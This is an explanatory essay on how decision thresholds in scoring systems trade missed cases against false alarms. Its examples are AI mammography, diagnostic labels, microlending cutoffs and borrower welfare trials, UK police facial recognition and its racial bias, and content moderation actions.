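A Swiss study shows how low scores can lead an AI to miss cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to past mammograms from three types of machine, with the AI deciding alone. The AI flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines, with a sensitivity of 90.5%, but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, with a sensitivity of 65.7%. When the researchers chose a separate threshold for each type, the AI flagged 12.7% of all images instead of 18.6%, and overall sensitivity was slightly higher. Sensitivity for the Philips machines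 was still only 77.1%, and the researchers suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

These thresholds were chosen to maximise Youden's index, which is the same as Peirce's measure from 1884. With 130 cancers among 22,673 mammograms, maximising the index treats one missed cancer as equally bad as 173 false alarms. A screening programme might want that ratio, but should choose it deliberately.

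Updates to the AI could also change its scores. Lång and colleagues are keeping the MASAI mammograms so that they can run newer versions of the AI on them. This will show which women would get a different score, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new score.

### Passing on only the likeliest diagnosis

A threshold can also fail when the person who needs the score never sees it. Many medical AI systems calculate a probability for each possible diagnosis but report only the most likely one. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) call this "hardening" the prediction and illustrate it with an invented patient who has chest pain.

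| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (reduced blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |

The patient's overall risk is the sum of the last column, 5.57%. If the software reports only "reflux", a doctor who looks up the risk for reflux will find 0.1%. The label is the best single guess, so a test of diagnostic accuracy would not reveal this underestimate.

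Humpherys and Jones separate two errors here. The label hides the other probabilities, so the doctor can't tell this patient from someone who almost certainly has reflux. The doctor also uses the risk for people who *have* reflux, although the software has only predicted it. A hospital could correct the second error by recording what happens to everyone the software labels "reflux". If half of them have a 5.57% risk and half have a 0.5% risk, the average will be about 3%, which is right for the group but understates the risk for the first half and overstates it for the second.

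The label alone is sometimes enough to guide a decision. In one breast imaging example, the category "probably benign" is meant for findings with a cancer risk of up to 2%. A "probably benign" finding has a 1% risk and a "suspicious" one has a 6% risk. If the software is 90% sure that a finding is probably benign, with a 10% chance that it is suspicious, the overall risk is 1.5%, which is within the limit. If it is only 70% sure, the risk is 2.5% and the label is misleading.

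Averaging the risks assumes that each diagnosis is equally dangerous for everyone who has it, but a clot in the lung may be much more dangerous for a frail patient than for a healthy one. Humpherys and Jones show that when this assumption fails, the average can be further from the truth than the figure for the most likely label, even if the software's probabilities are correct.

They also describe how the label could affect insurance. Suppose an insurer pays for a scan when the risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. The patient with chest pain qualifies at 5.57%, but a computer that receives only the code for reflux will reject the request. A computer that approves scans only when a serious cause is more likely than not will also reject it, because the three serious causes have a combined probability of only 30%. If the request lists only the two harmless causes but states that other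 causes have a combined probability of 30%, the insurer can still calculate a range for the patient's risk. If the missing causes carry risks of 10% to 50%, the patient's overall risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, which is enough to approve the scan.

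## What happens to borrowers when a lender moves its cutoff?

A lender can work out its harm ratio from its own accounts, whereas a hospital has to ask someone how bad a missed cancer is. The interest earned on a good loan and the money lost on a bad one determine the riskiest applicant worth lending to. The resulting cutoff is right for the lender but may be wrong for the people who apply, and the lender's records contain very little that would show this.

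### The lender's break-even point

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a South African lender that made small four-month loans at 11.75% interest a month, charged on the original amount. A customer who borrowed 1,000 rand owed four payments of 367.50 rand, or 1,470 in total. Before staff costs, the lender earned 470 rand if she repaid everything and lost 1,000 if she repaid nothing.

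Here the condition is default and the action is refusal. A miss is lending to someone who defaults, which costs 1,000. A false alarm is refusing someone who would have repaid, which costs 470 in lost interest. The harm ratio m is therefore 1,000/470, or 2.1, and the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is at least 32%.

If defaulters typically make one payment before they stop, the loss falls to 632.50 rand and the cutoff rises to 43%. The cutoff depends just as much on the interest rate. A bank that earned only 100 rand on the same loan, and got nothing back from defaulters, would have to refuse anyone with a default risk of 9% or more. Lenders that charge more interest can approve riskier people because the customers who repay cover the losses on those who don't.

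### Scores that count profit

Accuracy and AUC ignore these amounts, so some credit researchers rate models by profit instead. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) discusses two such measures, both built on a table of costs and benefits. *Maximum profit* is the profit per applicant at the model's best cutoff. *Expected maximum profit* averages this maximum over the possible values of the uncertain costs.

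Suppose 300 people apply for the South African loan, and a calibrated model gives 100 of them a 10% risk of default, 100 a 35% risk and 100 a 60% risk. The lender doesn't yet know whether defaulters will pay nothing or make two payments before defaulting.

| Loss on each default | Best cutoff | Whom the lender approves | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rand | 32% | The 10% group | 108 rand |
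| 265 rand | 64% | Everyone | 213 rand |

If the two losses are equally likely, the expected maximum profit is 160 rand. This is slightly optimistic, because the lender can average that much only if it learns the loss before setting the cutoff. If it has to set the cutoff first, its best policy is to approve the 10% and 35% groups, for an average profit of 148 rand.

Other profit measures differ in detail. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) includes the share of the money the lender recovers after a default, and links the cutoff to an upper limit on total losses. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) defines a Nigerian lender's profit as revenue from repaid loans minus losses from unpaid ones. These formulas count only borrowers' payments, so a woman who uses the loan to keep her job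 and a woman who skips meals to repay it each add 470 rand.

It would be easy to add the borrower to the formula. If a repaid loan is worth b rand to her and a default costs her d, the cutoff becomes

(470 + b) / (1,470 + b + d)

With b at 1,000 and d at 500, the lender should approve people with a risk of up to 49%. With b at 100 and d at 2,000, the limit should be 16%. Counting the effects on borrowers could therefore move the cutoff a long way in either direction, and the lender needs to know how loans affect them to choose which.

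### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them, a problem called selective labels. If it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of those 600 default, the lender has records of 60 misses and no false alarms, even if all 400 refused applicants would have repaid. This can make the lender too strict, because its managers see every bad loan but no wrongful refusals.

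*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods of reject inference, which means filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants. The simplest method trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label the refused ones as good or bad, and trains again on everybody, which can spread the first model's mistakes. Another, called *parcelling*, sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band. If 20% of approved applicants in a band default, the lender might assume 30% for the refused ones, though nothing in its data can confirm that rate.

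As with bail decisions, the guess is hardest when staff have overruled the score for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant.

The gap in the data also affects testing, because a model usually looks better on approved applicants than it would on everyone who applies. The approved group leaves out the people whom the last model considered riskiest. Kozodoi and colleagues could check this because their micro-lending data included loans that the lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference improved models only modestly and that better evaluation helped more. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws possible outcomes for refused applicants from estimates of their risk, then averages the model's results over approved and refused applicants together. Using it to decide what share of applicants to approve raised profit by about 8%.

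Reject inference estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid. Even if it were perfect, it wouldn't show how being refused affected them. To learn that, a lender has to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and compare them with those it still refuses.

### A second look in South Africa

In a 2004 experiment published in 2010, Karlan and Zinman persuaded the South African lender to approve some applicants it would otherwise have refused. The lender normally refused half of its new applicants. At eight branches, loan officers sorted the people they were refusing into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly assigned 325 of the marginal applicants to be approved and the other 462 to be refused. The applicants did not know about the experiment.

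The officers' pay depended partly on how their loans performed, and they approved only 53% of the 325 applicants. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone in the two groups, whether or not they got a loan. The effect on those who got one was roughly twice as large as the figures below.

Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households. Applicants in the approval group were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. They also had higher incomes, although that result was less certain (p = 0.06). Many borrowers had spent the money on transport, so some may have kept their jobs because they could still get to work. But 11 points is a very large effect for loans with a median size of $127, and the groups differed by only 2.8 points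 on a direct question about leaving a job.

Mental health got slightly worse on average, mainly because of stress, but this result is shaky because a software fault left out the relevant questions for almost half the people. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, notes that men had fewer symptoms of depression even though they felt more stress. The combined effect across all outcomes was small and positive.

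The lender gained too, making about 201 rand ($32) on each marginal loan after staff costs, so its old cutoff had been too strict even judged by profit alone. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans.

These results apply to people an officer considered nearly good enough, and mostly to the half the officer then chose. They don't show what would happen if the lender approved the 705 hopeless cases.

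### Automatic approval in Nigeria

In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) tested a looser policy with a Nigerian company that lends through a phone app. The app scores people based on how they use their phones. Loans usually last 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month. The company automatically approved a random half of the study's 46,937 new applicants whatever their score, unless it suspected fraud. The other half had to pass the usual cutoff. The company also varied the size of the first loan at random, from about $3 to $36.

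About three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 people by phone. Among applicants below the cutoff, automatic approval increased borrowing from the company by $30 and raised well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 61st. Most of the improvement came from a fall in depression. Larger first loans had no clear effect on well-being. The researchers found no significant change in income, spending or the ability to cope with emergencies, and ruled out large changes in either direction. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reaches the same conclusions.

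The effect on well-being is surprisingly large. Automatic approval raised the share of people with any loan by 37 percentage points. If all the benefit went to those extra borrowers, each gained about 0.76 standard deviations. A typical cash transfer programme improves mental health by about 0.1, though it gives people far more money. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that small sums matter most in an emergency, and that people may feel safer knowing they can borrow again. The survey could also be unrepresentative, since it covers only 3% of the people invited. Borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the money when they answered, so some of the harm from repayment may have come later.

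Neither experiment shows what happened to the people who defaulted. Suppose 72 of 100 borrowers repay and gain 10 units each, while 28 default and lose 15 each. Borrowers gain 3 units on average, although more than a quarter of them are worse off. Comparing defaulters with the refused group wouldn't show how the loans affected them, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have defaulted. In Nigeria, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, and the company barred them from further loans. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* notes that many people default because of a temporary setback and then lose access to credit that would have been useful.

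In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson compared applicants just above and just below a digital lender's cutoff. They found no harm to financial well-being from access to loans, even though most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees. *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a review of the wider evidence by Innovations for Poverty Action, concludes that the average borrower saw a modest improvement in well-being but no economic gain.

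### When more loans lower a group's credit scores

The trials moved the cutoff for everyone. A lender might instead loosen it for one group, to make up for a lower approval rate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this would help the group. They measured the effect by the change in people's credit scores, for which higher means safer. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. For someone whose chance of repaying is r, the expected change is

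75r − 150(1 − r)

A loan raises a borrower's credit score on average only if her chance of repaying, r, is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan expects a profit only if r is above 80%. It will therefore refuse someone with a 75% chance of repaying, even though a loan would raise her score by about 19 points on average.

Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans, when the lender approves the safest people first. They call this the *outcome curve*. The table gives five points on the curve for an invented group.

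| Share of the group with loans | Repayment chance of the last fifth added | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 40% | −7.5 |
| 100% | 20% | −28.5 |

A lender that cared only about profit would lend to 20% of the group. Lending to 40% raises the group's average score the most, but each extra loan costs the lender half the profit from one good loan. Between 44% and 67.5%, the average score still rises, but by less than it would at 20%. At 67.5% the gains and losses cancel, and above that the average score falls.

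In this model, a profit-seeking lender can't cause a decline if its ratio of loss to profit is higher than the borrowers' ratio of penalty to gain, which here is 150/75, or 2. Liu and colleagues consider this condition normal for banks. The South African lender barely meets it, with a ratio of 2.1. If its defaulters made one payment before defaulting, the ratio would be 1.3, and the most profitable cutoff would include people whose scores would be expected to fall.

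Suppose the lender has to approve the same share of both groups. If one group is much larger and 80% of its members get loans, the most profitable common rate will be close to 80%, and the smaller group's scores will fall. If the groups are closer in size, the common rate may be near 40%, and the smaller group's scores will rise.

Another rule requires the lender to approve the same share of the people *who would repay* in each group. This is often gentler, but it can also cause a decline, and can even reduce lending to the group it is supposed to help. For example, suppose 30 of 100 people in that group have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance. If the lender approves the 30, it reaches 89% of the people who would repay. In a second group, 60 people have a 90% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. The lender approves the 60, twice as many as in the first group, but reaches only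 66% of those who would repay. It may then cut lending to the first group to make the shares equal.

Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the lender's loss on a default was four times its profit on a good loan, approving each racial group at the same rate lowered the average score of Black borrowers. It did not lower the average when the loss was ten times the profit, because a more cautious lender approves fewer people in both groups. Approving the same share of those who would repay in each group did not lower the average in either case.

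The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. The South African trial offers a rough check. At a repayment rate of 71.5%, the formula predicts an average gain of 11 points per marginal borrower. Karlan and Zinman found no change in scores after one or two years, though applicants in the approval group were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a score at all. Those applicants also had more work and less hunger, so people's lives can improve even when their credit scores don't.

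*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method that can use any recorded later outcome, such as a person's savings rate, instead of a formula for the effect of a loan. A lender would still have to collect those outcomes.

### What newer studies of lending models measure

Much of the research on lending algorithms measures what happens to the lender. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human staff and had 6.8% lower default rates. Fewer defaults probably spared some borrowers trouble, but these figures leave out applicants the algorithm refused but staff would have approved. SME Finance Forum's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2026) presents a US study that also looks at who gets credit, which is closer to borrowers' concerns but doesn't show whether the credit helped them.

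*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform. The platform's model ignored race and gender to comply with fair lending law. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, who therefore got relatively cheap loans. Including race and gender would correct both errors and presumably make loans more expensive for Black borrowers. Coots and colleagues use the lender's profits to infer who benefited. A low price clearly helps someone who repays, but if the model also approves people who can't repay, some of them may end up in the declining part of Liu's outcome curve.

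A few studies follow the borrowers. NBER's *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* describes research on businesses that each applied to several lenders. Lenders that relied heavily on cash flow were 2.4 percentage points more likely to approve owners under 40. The researchers then checked whether the businesses survived and found no sign that these lenders were taking excessive risks.

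In *Profits and Social Impacts*, Athey, Fava and colleagues reanalyzed experiments in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia in which lenders approved marginal applicants at random. They used machine learning to predict which loans would be most profitable, and estimated how much each loan raised household income. Lending only to the most profitable third of applicants would have increased profit margins in South Africa and the Philippines, but it could have meant fewer loans for women and people on low incomes.

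*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used phone data from the lender Tala to measure how borrowers in Kenya fared. *Digital credit access boosts financial well-being, study finds* (Adar, 2025) reports that people whom the lender approved at random had higher incomes, better job prospects and more money in their mobile accounts. The gain in income differs from the Nigerian result. Kenyan borrowers have complained about how lenders collect repayments. Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans financial health despite shortfalls* quotes a woman whose lender began calling for repayment within days of paying out the loan, and reports that some lenders still contact borrowers' friends and relatives, although this is now illegal. A lender could stop doing this without changing its model or cutoff.

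## What happens when police change the threshold for a face match?

The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million photographs of people who have been in police custody. When an officer has a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a shop's security camera, software can compare it with all of these photographs. It scores how similar each face is to the suspect's and shows the officer the photographs that score above a threshold. In autumn 2024 police chiefs raised this threshold because the software was picking out the wrong people too often in some groups. They lowered it again a month later.

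In these searches, a miss means the suspect's photograph is in the database but the software doesn't show it. A false positive means the suspect isn't in the database and the software shows someone else. The score measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person, so police can't calculate the best threshold from a harm ratio alone. They also need the error rates at each threshold.

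### What the laboratory found

Those rates come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the database's software, made by the German company Cognitec. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. They added one portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches for people whose portrait was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose portrait was not.

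| Threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it is extremely good at finding people who are in the collection. But without a threshold, it also returns a lookalike for anyone who isn't in it.

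If half of all suspects are in the database, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds one false positive for every 20 or more extra correct matches. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 adds about 1.6 false positives for each extra correct match, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 adds 65 false positives for each one. A police force would have to consider a missed suspect far worse than a wrong lead to justify that last step.

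The averages don't show the large differences between groups. There were no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, but at 0.80 nearly all the false positives came from searches for Asian and Black people.

| Group | Sensitivity at 0.90 | Sensitivity at 0.80 | False positive rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
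| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the gap between groups in false positives but creates one in missed matches. At 0.90, the software fails to find 17% of the Black men it should find, compared with 1% at 0.80. No threshold in the test gave every group the same rates of both mistakes.

A false positive harms someone in the database other than the suspect, usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who these people would be at a threshold of 0.70 if the suspects had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people recently arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the software's list. For Asian men the figures were 7% and 27%, and for White men 69% and 29%.

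### Up and down again

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to reconstruct what happened. Police had been able to search the database by face since 2014. After a 2021 software update, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, found that searches returned seven times as many correct matches. It also found more false positives for women than for men.

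In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a laboratory review that wrong matches were more likely when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

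The council acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias. The objection was that it also removed leads, so that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office adds that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. On this view, a wrong match wastes a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed one could leave a rapist free.

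Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition in London, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time and harm the people in the photographs.

The fall from 56% to 14% can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

| Per 1,000 searches | Few suspects in the database | Many suspects in the database |
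|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the database | 150 | 560 |
| Correct matches, lower threshold | 150 | 560 |
| False positives, lower threshold | 410 | 0 |
| Correct matches, higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| False positives, higher threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Correct matches lost by raising it | 10 | 420 |

In the left-hand case, the higher threshold removes 410 wrong leads and 10 good ones. In the right-hand case, it removes three-quarters of the good leads and no wrong ones. The truth is probably somewhere in between. To find out, the council could have checked a sample of the lost matches to see how many led to the right person.

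The laboratory's rates don't supply the missing information either. Its photographs were mostly clear, and a high threshold would probably reject more correct matches for blurred pictures from security cameras. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection, which gives the software far more chances to find a lookalike. The false positive rate of 0.0% at a threshold of 0.90 is also uncertain, because finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300.

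The forces also had more than two options. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.85 kept most of the correct matches and removed most of the false positives. Police could use a low threshold for a murder, where missing a suspect is very harmful, and a higher one for shoplifting. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold, so outsiders can't tell what harm ratio it implies.

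The data protection regulator, the ICO, didn't know about the bias until late 2025. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. The software had matched him with footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited (Wilding and Booth, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). Police handcuffed him and held him for almost ten hours. He offered evidence that he had been in work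 meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary.

Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying that the investigating officers had compared the images themselves and decided that he matched.

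His photograph was in the database only because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and then released him without further action. Police have now taken a second photograph, which the software could also match to a stranger. A false positive can therefore make later ones more likely for the same person.

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and expected to start using it in 2026. The new national system was still under development when Wilding and Booth reported Choudhury's arrest early that year, and police were running about 25,000 searches a month on the old one.

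A test that finds no statistically significant bias offers little reassurance unless it was large. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software gave a false positive in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women, and even that difference was not statistically significant in the laboratory's test. The new system will also need a threshold, and police forces could again ask for a lower one if the system returns few leads.

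### The same cameras in two places

Police also use *live* facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a face scores above the threshold, officers nearby get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, UK forces scanned 8.6 million faces this way in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before.

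London's main force, the Metropolitan Police or Met, is the largest user. In 2024–25 it had 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, began a pilot at London stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the cameras.

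| | Met, 2024–25 | Railway pilot, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | About 330,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 0 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| PPV | 99.5% | 0% |

The false alert rates are almost the same, although one false alert is too few to measure the railway's rate precisely. The PPVs are at opposite extremes because PPV depends on the base rate, as with any test for a rare condition. If the railway cameras had found people on their watchlist as often as the Met's did, they would have raised about 217 correct alerts.

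The threshold doesn't explain the difference, because the British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* give it as 0.64, the same as the Met's. But the railway watchlist includes only people of interest to that force, and its policy describes a typical list as several hundred to a few thousand people. The Met's lists have recently had about 17,000 to 19,000. Any given passer-by is less likely to be on a shorter list.

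The pilot continued after June. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by the end of September it had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. By then, the British Transport Police had extended the trial to November and to Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026).

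A Met pilot of similar size had very different results. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met ran cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past, and there was one false alert, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* reports more than 170 arrests. The Met also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same months a year earlier, but without a comparison area, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

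Even within the Met, the rate of alerts varies greatly from place to place. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from January to mid-October, all with a threshold of 0.64. On one day in May, cameras in Lewisham raised 15 correct alerts from 7,158 faces. On one day in August, cameras near Leicester Square raised one from 28,189. The rate of correct alerts per face was about 60 times higher in Lewisham, with almost the same watchlist.

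In total, the deployments on the list cover about 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts, of which 17 were confirmed as false. Officers classed about 50 others as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of these were wrong, the PPV would be about 98%.

### Which number each side quotes

The Metropolitan Police usually divides its false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a rate of 0.0003% and calls it "exceptionally low". This is a fair measure of the average risk of a false alert when someone walks past a camera, but a poor measure of whether the cameras are useful. A camera that never raised an alert would have a rate of zero, just as a forecaster who never predicted a tornado could beat Finley's accuracy.

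For the railway pilot, where the only alert was false, Big Brother Watch divides the number of false alerts by the total number of alerts. This calculation shows how often officers at a station can expect an alert to be wrong. The same calculation for the Met would show that 99.5% of alerts were correct.

The official guidance also measures false alerts against the number of faces scanned. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, suggests that false alerts should be no more than 1 in 1,000 people in most situations. At that rate, the Met would have had about 3,147 false alerts in 2024–25 alongside its 2,067 correct ones, and its PPV (the share of alerts that are correct) would have been 40%. The railway pilot would have had about 330 false alerts and no correct ones. A force could therefore stay within the guidance even if most of the people it stopped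 had been wrongly identified.

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. A Big Brother Watch officer called this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half were Black, and about 1% of the time if 40% were. The Met often uses the cameras in areas where a larger share of residents are Black than in London as a whole, so it would need to estimate the share among people who walked past rather than use the figure for the whole city.

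A correct alert also doesn't always give police a reason to arrest someone. The Met made 962 arrests from its 2,077 alerts (46%). Its watchlists include people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders, and officers may stop them, find that they are complying and let them go. The Met counts such a stop as a success for the software. Whether the stop was worth making depends on how much it protects other people and burdens the person stopped.

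### The people the cameras miss

Neither force's results include misses. If a wanted man walks past and the software doesn't recognise him, nobody knows he was there, and the system deletes his face data automatically. The Met's list of deployments has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces, but none for misses.

The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* explains how a force can estimate them:

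1. Staff volunteers go on a special test watchlist.
2. They walk past the cameras, and the force counts how many times they do so.
3. The force divides the number of correct alerts by the number of walks, which gives the *true recognition rate*, another name for sensitivity.

If volunteers walk past 50 times and set off 45 alerts, the sensitivity is 90%. If the Met's cameras had the same sensitivity for people on its real watchlist, they missed about 230 of them in 2024–25. If the sensitivity was 50%, they missed more than 2,000.

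The test could easily overstate how well the cameras work. Volunteers have no reason to hide their faces, and their photographs are probably clear and recent. A wanted person's photograph might be an old one taken in custody, and he might walk through a station with his head down. According to the railway force's policy, the software may also miss more people when an area is busy.

Without a figure for misses, the railway results don't show whether anyone on the watchlist walked past the cameras. If nobody did, the force should try other stations or a different watchlist, because lowering the threshold would achieve nothing and would probably add false alerts. If some people did and the cameras failed to recognise them, the force should improve the cameras or lower the threshold.

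### What an officer's check can catch

In both kinds of search, a person is supposed to review each match before police act on it. The laboratory tested only the software, so its error rates don't show how many mistakes officers catch. The Met's figures provide limited evidence of this for live cameras, which falsely flagged ten people in 2024–25. Officers didn't stop four of them, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none.

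An officer doing a live check can look at the person's face and ask who they are, but an officer reviewing a database search has only two pictures. The software has also picked the most similar faces out of 19 million, so a strong likeness is much weaker evidence than it would be if the suspect had come to police attention in some other way. If the software shows officers 1,000 wrong people and they correctly reject 99% of them, ten innocent people still become suspects.

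In November 2026 a Kentucky court ruled that an uncorroborated facial recognition match can't justify an arrest. British police forces have similar guidance of their own, to treat a match as intelligence and not as fact. Deciding what counts as corroboration is difficult. An officer who looks at the same two pictures is repeating the software's comparison, whereas phone records or a stolen item would be new evidence. If Thames Valley Police had needed such evidence, they could have looked into Choudhury's work meetings before arresting him.

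A rule requiring independent evidence before any arrest would also affect the choice of threshold. If a false positive leads to some extra checks instead of a night in a cell, it does much less harm, and a force can better justify a low threshold. The forces that wanted more leads in 2024 would have had a stronger case if they had agreed to such a rule.

Even a live check can harm the person stopped. In February 2024 the Met's cameras flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker in London, because he looked like his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers held him for about 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. An average of three false alerts per million faces is a poor guide to Thompson's own risk, because he could set off an alert whenever he walks past a camera as long as his brother is on the list.

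Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch took the Met to court and lost in April 2026. They argued that the Met's policy gave individual officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for, but not that the cameras themselves were unlawful, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The High Court found that the policy set sufficient limits. It didn't have to decide whether the benefits of the cameras justified the intrusion, or how many false alerts would be too many.

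The judges also indicated that a discrimination claim might succeed with proper evidence. A claimant would probably need to know how many people of each ethnic group had walked past the cameras, but the Met's list of deployments gives only the total number of faces.

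## How do platforms choose between wrongful removals and missed threats?

Facebook and Instagram users post hundreds of billions of items every three months, almost all of them harmless. People can't check every item the way a police officer can check every face match before making an arrest, so software has to pick out the ones that might break the rules. The platform also has more options than a court or a clinic usually does. It can put a warning label on a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, remove it, ban its author or report the author to the police.

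### A threshold for each action

Each action needs its own threshold because each does a different amount of harm when the software is wrong. In the invented example below, one unit is the harm of putting a warning label on a harmless post.

| Action | Harm if the post is harmless | Harm if it breaks the rules | Best for scores of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 12 | Under 20% |
| Label it | 1 | 8 | 20–50% |
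| Demote it | 4 | 5 | 50–75% |
| Remove it | 16 | 1 | 75% or more |

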